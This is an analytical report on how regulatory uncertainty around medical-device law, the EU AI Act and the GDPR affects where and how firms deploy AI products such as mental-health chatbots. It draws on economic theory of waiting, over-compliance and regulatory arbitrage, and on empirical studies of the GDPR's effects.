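# Does regulatory uncertainty push AI deployment toward less scrutinized uses and jurisdictions?

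## What is regulatory uncertainty, and what can a firm do about it?

A chatbot that comforts distressed people may or may not be a medical device, and its maker often cannot tell which. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, last revised its guidance, *Device characterisation, regulatory qualification and classification*, in July 2026. Under that guidance, software is generally a device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple tasks such as storing or passing on information. An AI chatbot does more than such tasks, so whether it is a device depends on its purpose, which depends largely on how the maker describes it. An app that helps with poor sleep purely for well-being is not a device, but it becomes one if the maker adds that it can prevent depression. The maker does not fully control the outcome, because the MHRA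 also infers a medical purpose when primary care clinicians regularly recommend a "well-being" app to people with moderate depression.

American makers know little more. On November 6, 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, asked outside advisers about generative AI for mental health. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a status tracker from an app maker, could identify no later guidance as of September 29, 2026. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices then held 1,614 authorizations, none of them for a generative-AI product that treats or diagnoses a mental-health condition. In October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (RAPS, 2026), a news item from a professional society for regulatory specialists.

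### Four kinds of uncertainty

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing whether a rule applies to a product, what the rule requires, how the authorities will enforce it, or when it takes effect. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a research review for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, uses a similar definition but leaves out the start date. Recent experience with the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI according to risk, suggests that the definition should include it.

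The chatbot maker is unsure whether a rule applies at all, and the AI Act has raised the same doubt on a larger scale. Many products are "high-risk" under the Act, the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban, only if their AI is a "safety component". EU legislators conceded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that the original definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified.

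A firm may know that a law covers it and still not know what would satisfy the regulator. The AI Act relies on technical standards, and a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff have since updated. In the US, the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for a November meeting, acknowledges that manufacturers may not understand what level of evidence they need.

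A firm can be unsure whether a rule will be enforced even when the rule itself is clear. For example, the FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce device rules against certain low-risk software, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The agency describes this as its intention "at this time", so the policy can change after a firm has relied on it.

The start date of the AI Act's high-risk duties was uncertain for most of a year. The law set it at August 2, 2026, but on November 19, 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties, and the final text appeared on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Legislators cited delays in standards and national authorities. An announcement of the deal in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* said the aim was to prevent legal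 uncertainty. But firms deciding that spring whether to pay for compliance work probably still felt uncertain, because they had to either prepare for August or rely on a postponement that was not yet law.

Stringency is how much a rule demands once its meaning is clear. The FDA's full approval process for high-risk devices is stringent, but firms know broadly what it involves. A wellness app may face no FDA requirements at all, but nobody can say exactly where the line between a wellness app and a device falls. Stringency and uncertainty are distinct, but they compound each other. A firm that doesn't know whether it must run a clinical trial before selling a product may have to give the product up, while uncertainty about whether a light rule applies does it little harm.

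Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. They find mixed evidence on the effects of regulation but consistent evidence on the effects of uncertainty. But most of that evidence concerns investment, patents and delay, and one of the studies they cite is about monetary policy. It is relevant to whether a new product appears at all, but much less so to where a firm deploys it instead.

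### Five responses, and which of them move the risk

A firm that is unsure about regulation can wait, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that delay may be rational when an investment is hard to reverse. The firm can also over-comply by assuming the strictest reading of the law and meeting it. For example, the chatbot maker might seek device certification that the law never required, which is expensive and suits large companies better than small ones.

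A cheaper option is relabeling, where the firm changes the product's claims or functions so that it falls into a less strictly regulated class. For instance, it might replace "depression" with "stress" on its website.

The remaining two responses concern geography. A firm can launch elsewhere first, which determines who its first users are, or it can withhold a whole product or a single feature from a jurisdiction, temporarily or permanently. One release can involve both. As of January 2026, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a user's health records, in the US, but was withholding it from the UK and the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures, as Pye reported in *ChatGPT Health* (2026). A firm can also withhold a product after launch. Slingshot AI pulled its therapy chatbot Ash from the UK that same month over regulatory concerns, as Aguilar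 reported in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* (2026).

Displacement is the movement of an activity to a use, place or provider under less scrutiny. Waiting does not count, because the activity stops rather than moves. Over-compliance does not count either, and it often brings more outside scrutiny. Relabeling is the clearest case, because the same software continues under lighter rules. Launching elsewhere counts only if the other place checks the product less. For example, a London firm that launched its mental-health app in Germany first would be moving toward scrutiny. Withholding a product counts only if the people who would have used it switch to a substitute that fewer outsiders check.

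### What "less scrutinized" means

Scrutiny is checking by someone outside the firm who has the power to require changes, before or after launch. The same product can get more of it in one country than in another. Great Britain still applies medical device rules derived from older EU law, which put much mental-health software in Class I. The maker certifies Class I software itself and registers it with the MHRA. Under the EU's current rules, nearly all mental-health software that counts as a device is in Class IIa or above, and an outside assessor has to approve it.

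In practice the gap is smaller. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, and the MHRA points out that many app stores treat the UK as one market, so a developer who lists a device in one of those stores has to satisfy both sets of rules.

Less scrutiny does not always mean more harm, because regulators deliberately check low-risk products lightly. The FDA, for example, leaves alone a tool that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety, and another that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. The concern is that a product may get less scrutiny without becoming less risky. Relabeling a generative chatbot does not remove the risk that it will invent facts, fail to pass on important medical information or worsen a user's symptoms. Patients may also lose out if a firm keeps a useful and fairly safe product off the market because it cannot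 tell what the rules require, even though nobody has escaped supervision.

### The rules that firms face

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. It also covers firms outside the EU that sell to people there or track their behavior. An organization needs one of six legal grounds to use someone's data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not override. Sensitive data, such as health data, needs a further justification. Firms can launch without a permit, but they must judge their own compliance and write a risk assessment for high-risk uses. They answer afterward to a national data protection authority, which can fine them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A cross-border firm deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main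 EU base. Much of the uncertainty comes from the law's open terms. For example, reasonable authorities can differ on whether a company's interest in training an AI model outweighs the rights of the people in the data.

Medical device law, by contrast, puts the heaviest checks before sale. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. The least risky, in Class I, generally need no review before sale. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market, a route known as 510(k). If nothing comparable exists, the maker can file a "De Novo" request for the FDA to classify the new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product. The EU has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. From IIa upward, a notified body, an outside organization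 appointed by a national authority, assesses most products. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts at IIa and goes into Class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. These classes may change, because the Commission proposed looser classification for certain devices in December 2025, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's testing association, the TÜV-Verband, warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members sell certification, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

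A fintech sandbox is a program in which a financial firm tests a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, and dozens of countries followed. Typically a start-up with a new payment or lending service applies, and the regulator limits how many customers it may serve and for how long. The regulator may relax a rule for the test, grant a restricted license or explain how existing rules apply. Afterward the firm seeks full authorization or shuts the service down. AI regulators now use the same model. Each EU member state should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2027. The UK opened one for mental-health software on November 23, 2026, described in the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). The agency cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to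 support their mental health or wellbeing, and says some of those chatbots may be subject to device law while others may not.

The EU AI Act has four risk tiers, as the European Commission explains in *AI Act*. The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The high-risk tier covers AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. Systems for the listed uses are exempt if they pose no significant risk. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and the remaining systems have almost no duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The first eight bans have applied since February 2, 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and most other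 provisions since August 2, 2026. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began on December 2, 2026. High-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If the therapy chatbot's maker claims a medical purpose in the EU, even just in marketing copy, the software will almost certainly need assessment by a notified body, which will normally make it a high-risk AI system from August 2028. The amendment also gives firms a reason not to wait. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

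### Telling unclear rules from strict ones

A firm may relabel or withhold a product because the rule is unclear or because it is strict. Isolating the effect of uncertainty requires comparing cases where the rules are equally strict but differ in clarity. Most popular comparisons don't do this. Europe and the United States differ in how much their laws demand, how much venture capital is available, and how unified their markets are. A before-and-after study of the GDPR has a similar problem, because firms faced new obligations and new uncertainty at the same time in 2018.

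Suppose a developer certifies its own app as Class I and sells it in Great Britain but not in France, where EU rules would require assessment by a notified body. The classification rules are fairly plain in both places, so the stricter EU requirement, or the cost of meeting it, is a more likely cause than regulatory uncertainty.

Evidence on medical devices comes closer to a proper test. In one study that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite, firms that introduced the first device in a new category spent about one-third longer in the US approval process than later entrants. That gap alone is weak evidence that uncertainty caused the delay, because a first device also involves newer science and may deserve a longer review. But the delays fell when regulators issued objective guidance and laid out a clearer path. If the guidance kept the safety standard as high as before, clarity is the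 best explanation for the change.

The same logic applies to a single product over time. If a company withholds a feature and then releases it once the authorities explain what they want, without changing the duties, that points to uncertainty, whereas continuing to withhold it after the explanation points to stringency. Companies' statements about their own motives are weaker evidence, because it is easier to complain in public that the law is unclear than that it is too demanding.

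Cases that isolate the effect of uncertainty are rare, partly because clarifying a rule usually settles it in somebody's favor. The 2026 amendment redefined "safety component" so that providers could tell whether they were covered, but it also excluded AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance. A rise in European launches after July 2026 could therefore reflect either the clearer definition or its narrower scope.

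## What does economic theory predict when a rule is unclear?

Economic theory predicts several possible responses to an unclear rule. Research on investment explains why firms might wait. Research on vague legal standards explains why some firms might do more than the law requires and others less, and research on regulatory arbitrage explains why a firm might rearrange its product so that a lighter rule applies. Most of this work is about factories, polluters and tax planning, but it is still useful for AI because it identifies what a firm would have to believe about the rule, the regulator and its market to choose one response over another.

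### When it pays to wait

A firm has good reason to wait when it cannot undo an investment and expects to learn something important soon. Economists call this real-options reasoning because the chance to invest later resembles a financial option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't require the purchase.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $300, and the usual textbook rule is to build. But if the price falls, the factory will be worth only $550, and the firm cannot recover its $800. By waiting a year and building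 only if the price rises, the firm can expect a profit of $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86. Pindyck calculates that the firm should wait whenever the factory costs more than $642, even though its expected income is worth $1,100.

Ben Bernanke had already stated the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a working paper published as a journal article in 1983. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake times the expected size of that mistake. For the factory, a year's delay loses $100 of sales but saves about $73 by postponing the $800 payment, a net cost of about $27. Building now carries a 50% chance of a $250 loss next year, worth about $227 today, so the expected loss is about $114. The difference between $114 and $27 is Pindyck's $86, apart from rounding.

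Only possible bad news affects this calculation. A chance that the price will rise further does not make the firm build sooner, because it can still build next year if that happens. Likewise, when a developer fears a severe reading of a new rule, the chance of a mild reading gives it little reason to launch now, since it could still launch after that reading.

When uncertainty will be resolved matters as much as how large it is. Bernanke points out that uncertainty does not affect a firm's decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon, because the firm would learn nothing by waiting. In the spring of 2026, firms preparing for the AI Act's high-risk duties knew that legislators would settle the start date within months, so they had a strong reason to hold off on compliance spending. By contrast, a firm may wait years for an authority or a court to say how the GDPR's "legitimate interest" test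 applies to a particular product, so it might as well decide based on the current odds. A rule under revision may therefore cause more delay than one that has been vague for a decade.

Bernanke's own example also suggests that investment can take a different form after a pause. In an economy that imports its energy, exporters form a cartel and prices rise. Investors can build energy-hungry machines, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving ones, which pay the same either way. They keep building energy-hungry machines while the cartel looks temporary. When they can no longer predict whether it will last, they build nothing, although both types would earn a positive return. Once the cartel starts to look permanent, they spend their accumulated funds on energy-saving machines in a burst. A firm that pauses over an unclear AI rule could likewise resume with a different product,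 designed for whichever version of the rule lasts.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard treatment, applies this reasoning to new products and hiring as well as to equipment. It fits software less well than factories, because a firm can withdraw a chatbot, as Slingshot AI did with Ash in the UK. But the firm cannot recover the money it spent on certification, or any fine for the time the product was on sale. Firms are therefore most likely to wait where expensive compliance comes before launch, as with medical devices, and less likely to wait under a law like the GDPR, where they launch first and answer to an authority later. Pindyck also notes that some firms cannot wait, for example because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. AI developers often believe they are in that position.

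### Too much compliance, or too little

Real-options reasoning assumes that a firm will learn what the rule requires before it has to act. But many legal standards, such as "reasonable care", stay vague until a court or regulator applies them to something a firm has already done. Craswell and Calfee (1984) addressed this problem in the law review article *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, and the mathematics is in a companion paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

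In their model a firm chooses how much risk, x, to impose on other people. More risk brings the firm a larger benefit, B(x), and causes more harm, L(x). The law permits risk up to some limit, but the firm finds out where the limit lies only after it has chosen. F(x) is the probability that the limit will turn out to be below x, which would make the firm liable for all the harm. Its expected profit is

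P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Society does best at a level x*, where slightly more risk would add exactly as much harm as benefit. At that level, the firm's profit changes with x at the rate

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where the prime marks indicate rates of change. If the result is positive, the firm gains by taking more risk than x* and under-complies. If it is negative, the firm gains by being more careful than x* and over-complies.

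The positive part of the formula reflects the chance of escaping liability. A firm with a 40% chance of escaping it ignores 40% of any additional harm. The negative part reflects the benefit of extra precaution, which makes the firm less likely to have to pay anything, including for harm that a law-abiding firm would also have caused.

The balance between them depends heavily on the penalty for a slight breach. If a firm just over the limit pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, its penalty is close to zero. The negative part of the formula then disappears, and uncertainty can only make the firm take too much risk. If even a slight breach brings a large penalty, over-compliance becomes more likely. Medical device law is closer to this second case. A chatbot that only just counts as a device needs the same assessment as other devices in its class before its maker can lawfully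 sell it. A cautious maker might drop useful functions so that the chatbot clearly doesn't count as a device.

A firm's response also depends on how uncertain the limit is. A firm that knows roughly where the limit lies has a strong reason to over-comply, because one more precaution may take it from probably unlawful to probably lawful. If the limit could be almost anywhere, the same precaution barely changes the odds of complying. Partial guidance could therefore make firms more cautious than full clarity would, while a very vague rule may hardly influence them.

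Regulators cannot solve the problem just by being fair on average. In one case Calfee and Craswell analyze, the limit is as likely to end up too strict as too lax, and firms still over-comply unless the best level of risk is close to zero. Lawmakers are traditionally advised to make up for weak enforcement by raising fines in proportion to the number of breaches that go unpunished, which works when firms pay only for the excess harm. If firms pay for all the harm, the same multiplier is too high and can lead to over-compliance.

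The firms in the model are identical, but differences among real firms could make them respond to the same rule in opposite ways. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the pull toward over-compliance, and visibility probably does too. A large company that expects an investigation might hold back a lawful feature, while a small app maker that expects nobody to look might release an unlawful one.

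Vague rules hurt some firms but not others. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that legal uncertainty leaves firms worse off when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement or bring larger penalties. Firms are indifferent to uncertainty about detection that comes from changes in a regulator's resources. A risk-neutral firm even gains from greater legal uncertainty if it acts only after a cautious regulator has approved its plans. The effect of a vague device rule may therefore depend on whether the maker asks the FDA before selling or sells based on its own guess about what the rule requires.

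Baker and Raskolnikov also explain why large companies sometimes ask for clear rules, even if those rules are less favorable to them. When the law becomes vaguer, a firm gains almost nothing by slightly adjusting its compliance effort, but it loses a lot from the greater chance that the regulator will disapprove. A company that says it prefers strict, clear rules to lenient, vague ones may therefore be sincere.

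### Changing which rule applies

A firm may also be able to change its legal treatment. Law professor Victor Fleischer gave the standard definition of regulatory arbitrage in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). It occurs when parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, and restructure the deal to reduce regulatory costs without unduly altering its underlying economics. He argues that legal, business, professional, ethical and political constraints limit the practice, and that when it succeeds, it shifts regulatory costs onto others and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

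Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, compares regulatory arbitrage with financial arbitrage, in which traders exploit a price difference between two identical assets. In regulatory arbitrage, the difference comes from the law. For example, a chatbot has two regulatory prices if it costs millions to certify as a treatment for depression and nothing to certify as an aid for stress.

Relabeling a product counts as arbitrage only if the underlying economics stay the same. A chatbot maker that changes only the wording on its website is engaging in arbitrage. One that removes the part of the software that assesses symptoms is not, because it has given up some of the product's value and possibly some of its danger. Launching abroad may not count as arbitrage either. A bank that moves its legal seat to a lenient country and keeps its old customers has engaged in arbitrage, but an app maker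 that sells to foreigners instead of its old customers has entered a different business.

Regulatory arbitrage depends on a difference in legal treatment, which can exist even when the rules are clear. Uncertainty encourages arbitrage by leaving room for a firm to argue that its product belongs in a more lightly regulated class, but discourages it by leaving a risk that the regulator will disagree. A clear boundary removes that risk and may show firms what to change to qualify for lighter treatment.

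### One launch under four kinds of rule

In an invented example, with all amounts in millions, a team can make one launch this year. The product is worth 10 at home, where a rule may apply to it, and 5 abroad, where there is no such rule. Relabeling the product would lose some customers and lower its value at home to 8.5. Compliance costs 4, and the fine for breaking the rule if it applies is 20. If the team waits a year, it learns whether the rule applies but keeps only 70% of the profit it could then have made. The team cares only about average profit, not risk.

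| Response | Rule clearly applies | 50% chance that it applies | Same, but regulator catches one breach in ten | Same 50% chance, but cost unclear and relabeling useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Relabel | −11.5 | 6.5 | 8.3 | −1.5 |
| Wait a year | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Launch abroad instead | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ignore the rule | −10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

When the rule clearly applies however the product is labeled, the team complies and earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the rule is costly but does not drive the product away.

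Now suppose the rule has only a 50% chance of applying and the regulator catches every breach. Ignoring the rule brings an expected fine of 10, equal to the profit. Relabeling reduces the chance that the rule applies to 10% and the expected fine to 2, so the team earns 8.5 − 2 = 6.5, slightly more than it would by complying. If the relabeled product still had more than a 12.5% chance of falling under the rule, complying would be better. If relabeling were impossible, the team would comply even though the rule has only a 50% chance of applying, which is the kind of over-compliance Calfee and Craswell describe.

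Without relabeling, the team's best response also depends on how likely the rule is to apply. Below about 17%, the team launches and takes the risk. Between about 17% and 36% it waits, and above that it complies. A small change in the regulator's hints could therefore lead the team to launch instead of wait.

Weak enforcement can make ignoring the rule the most profitable choice. If the regulator catches one breach in ten, the expected fine falls from 10 to 1, and ignoring the rule earns 9. Doubt about whether the rule applies has little effect here, because ignoring a rule that certainly applied would still earn 8, against 6 for complying. An observer who saw such a product on the market without approval, under a vague rule, could easily blame the vagueness when the cause was lax enforcement.

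In the last column, the regulator judges the product by what it does, regardless of its label, so relabeling no longer helps. The team also does not know whether compliance will cost 4 or 9, perhaps because the technical standards are late. Complying now earns 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 on average. If the team waits, it also learns the cost. It then has a 50% chance of earning 10, a 25% chance of earning 6 and a 25% chance of earning 1. The average is 6.75, and 70% of that is 4.7. Launching abroad earns the most, at 5. If the foreign market were worth 4, waiting would earn the most.

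Going abroad now is better than waiting only if the foreign opportunity disappears within the year. If it stays open and is still worth 5, a team that waits and finds that compliance costs 9 can still go abroad, which raises the value of waiting to 5.4. Uncertainty drives this team out only if the foreign market is attractive and open only briefly.

The odds that the rule applies and the fine are the same in the last three columns, but the best response differs: relabel, ignore the rule or go abroad. The best response depends on whether the team is unsure about coverage, enforcement or cost, and on whether it can improve its odds.

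### Software launches do not compete with one another

The example forces the team to choose between home and abroad. A manufacturer with money for one plant faces that choice, but a software firm usually does not, because it can sell the same product in both countries. Without the one-launch limit, the team in the last column would launch abroad for 5 and wait at home for 4.7, earning 9.7 in total. It would have launched abroad even if the home rules had been clear. Similarly, unclear European law may explain why a chatbot available in the US is missing from Europe, but it isn't why the chatbot is available in the US.

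Launches compete with one another when they draw on the same scarce resource. Investments compete in Bernanke's model because "investible resources" are limited, and he gives a small firm's line of credit and an industry's potential plant sites as examples. For an AI company, the scarce resource might be the staff who adapt and document the product for each market, the computing power that serves its users, or the capacity to run clinical trials. A company with enough chips for only some of its potential users, or a device maker that can run only one trial at a time, may well choose the places where it knows the rules.

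If unclear rules in one market push launches elsewhere, products should reach other markets sooner, or in larger numbers, than they otherwise would have. A gap between launch dates in two markets cannot establish this, because a company would also create a gap if it only delayed the launch in the market with unclear rules.

### Do firms actually wait?

A recent experiment supports real-options reasoning and separates uncertainty from stringency unusually well. In February 2026, Dolls, Link and colleagues (*When Do Firms Invest Green?*) asked 830 German manufacturers how willing they would be to invest in hypothetical projects that would cut their carbon emissions. For each project, the researchers randomly and independently varied the expected carbon price (stringency), from €50 to €200 per ton, and the range of possible prices around it (uncertainty). Raising the expected price from €50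 to €200 increased willingness to invest by 1.38 points on an 11-point scale, while widening the range from zero to plus or minus 100% reduced it by 1.27.

The projects were hypothetical, however, and the firms could only say how likely they were to invest. They could not choose to relocate, relabel or invest in something else. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty discourages a given project, but it doesn't show where the money would go instead. The same limit applies to the US evidence in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016), which links policy and regulatory uncertainty to canceled or delayed capital spending.

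Studies of companies' actual choices are less uniform. In *Regulatory Uncertainty* (2009), Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht examined companies that generated 80% of Germany's electricity. These companies had to plan investments without knowing how the EU's emissions trading scheme, which puts a price on carbon dioxide from power plants, would develop. They did not necessarily postpone investing, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to three motives: securing resources that would give a competitive advantage, using resources the companies already had, and relieving institutional pressure. The publisher's summary, *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), describes these as the benefits of moving before slower rivals, synergies with a company's other investments, and the need to meet social expectations.

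These motives fit Bernanke's rule. Each raises the cost of delay, and when that cost is high enough, it is right to invest under any amount of uncertainty. The study does undermine the simpler prediction that an unclear rule will always lead to a pause. As a case study of one industry, it cannot measure how much more the companies would have invested under settled rules. Still, AI developers share at least the first motive, since many fear that a rival will win their users while they wait.

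Research spending can even rise with uncertainty. *Waiting or Acting*, a *Management Science* study of polluting firms and US environmental policy, finds that they responded to regulatory uncertainty with more green innovation and research. To test whether uncertainty caused the increase, it uses political polarization in congressional votes on the environment and a 2018 federal proposal to change the rules on power plants. One explanation is that research makes a firm better able to respond later, which is more valuable when the future is harder to predict. Bernanke had similarly noted that investment might be attractive under uncertainty if the firm learns by investing. By that reasoning, an AI company unsure what a regulator will demand could have reason to spend more on safety testing, or to run a small trial, while it delays the full launch.

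Evidence from China shows the opposite effect. In *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, Wang, Wurgler and Zhang isolate uncertainty about government support by using changes in the weather, which affect air pollution and therefore how subsidies are allocated. Firms in cities with more of this uncertainty did less green research, filed fewer patent applications and employed fewer research staff. The effect may differ because these firms were unsure about subsidies rather than rules. Research can protect a polluter against a possible future rule, but it loses much of its value if the subsidy meant to fund it may not arrive.

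In a survey of electricity generation companies reported in the thesis *Regulatory Uncertainty and Nonmarket Capabilities*, most respondents disagreed that regulatory uncertainty reduces investment, and about 27% agreed. The answers were similar on whether uncertainty changes the type of investment, for instance by favoring small, flexible plants over large ones. Most companies also said they could shape policy or influence regulators' decisions. Most small app makers can't respond to an unclear rule in that way.

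## What did the GDPR do to products, investment and market exit?

When the GDPR arrived, app makers, websites and their investors had to react to a law that was both costly to follow and hard to interpret. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave firms until May 25, 2018 to comply. Economists have since measured what happened to funding, apps, profits and websites around that date. Garrett Johnson reviewed their work and found that it mostly documents harm to firms. But a developer may lose money when an app disappears, moves to a market with weaker rules or stops reading its users' contacts, and only the move to another market is displacement.

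### Venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared the funding of technology ventures in the EU with that of ventures in the US and the rest of the world. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group that a law affects and subtracts the change in a similar group that it does not affect. Suppose EU start-ups close 100 deals before a law and 90 after it, while American start-ups go from 100 to 110. If EU deals would otherwise have grown as American deals did, the law reduced them by 20, not 10. The method therefore assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption, and that the law had no effect on the comparison group.

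An early version of the study estimated that EU deals fell 17.6% relative to US deals and that the amount per deal fell 39.6%, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported that the published version found a 36% relative fall in investment. The losses were largest among ventures that were newer, worked with data or sold to consumers, which are the ones a privacy law should affect most.

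A relative fall does not show where the money went. In the example above, the 10 extra American deals might be deals that left Europe. Europe would then have lost only 10 deals, and the method would have counted each of them twice, as a European loss and as an American gain. But if the GDPR also hurt American start-ups with European users, the method would understate the damage.

The timing does not settle the cause either. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects on investment between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterward. If investors had expected the law's meaning to become clear once it took effect, real-options reasoning would predict the reverse, because they would have held back before 2018 and returned afterward. The drop that began in 2018 could reflect compliance costs that began that year, or doubts about the law that investors could ignore until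 authorities had the power to impose large fines.

In a later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors made fewer deals and invested less in the EU after May 2018, especially in newer and data-related ventures. Investors shifted toward ventures closer to home and relied more on investing jointly with others, particularly under a lead investor based in the EU. In the current version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) add that established American investors less often led a group or invested alone.

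Capital did move in this case, but an American start-up that serves Europeans has to follow the GDPR too, so American funding does not free its product from scrutiny. The growing role of European lead investors is weak evidence that uncertainty played a part, because local knowledge is more useful when a law is hard to interpret than when it is only expensive to follow. But local investors might also be better at judging how well a start-up copes with the expense.

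### Apps that left and apps that never came

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in one quarter as the GDPR took effect. Within a few quarters, about a third of all apps had gone. Developers also launched 47.2% fewer new apps.

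Janßen and colleagues could not find a comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, as did 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They take this as a sign that the GDPR had effects far outside Europe, but the figures would look the same if something else had removed the apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google's removal of outdated apps may explain the fall in the number of apps on its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar drop. Its count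 held steady from the first to the second quarter of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million.

This objection weakens the exit figure more than the entry figure. Launches of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can hardly have been the cause. Launches began to fall before May 2018, as one would expect from developers who knew the law was coming, though a market that was filling up might look similar.

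Janßen and colleagues confirmed that apps missing from the German version of the store had also left the versions for countries outside the EU. A developer who only wanted to avoid European law could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept selling it in India. The old apps left the market rather than being withheld only from Europe, which fits Google's clean-up at least as well as it fits the GDPR.

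The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so many probably earned too little to justify compliance work. In October 2019 the researchers surveyed 650 German app developers about the challenges of complying. Of these, 85% cited administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation".

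Most developers therefore complained about work and money rather than uncertainty about the law. But when a developer pays a lawyer to find out what a vague law requires, the fee is a cost of uncertainty, though the developer would naturally call it a compliance cost. For an app with a few hundred users, that fee may be enough to shut it down.

### Profits and the kind of innovation

The most quoted figures on profits are out of date. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), examined companies in 61 countries. *The GDPR effect*, by Frey and Presidente, reported that those targeting EU markets lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen still cited those numbers in April 2026. The published study, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), covers 31 countries and finds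 a much smaller effect.

The published version leaves out EU firms and compares 276,638 others by how much of their industry's output went to EU consumers before the GDPR. Across all industries, neither profits nor sales changed significantly. Among firms in information and communication technology, profits fell by 2.1% for each additional standard deviation of exposure to EU consumers, and sales did not change. One-off expenses rose by about a fifth and staff costs by about a tenth, while ordinary operating costs stayed flat.

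These changes look like the cost of new systems and data protection staff. The effect on profits was no longer statistically detectable from 2019 onward, although the data for that year are thin. Uncertainty about what the GDPR meant lasted much longer, so if it had been depressing profits, the effect should probably have lasted too. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall in profits, and their data underrepresent small firms. Profit data also provide little evidence about products that firms decided not to build.

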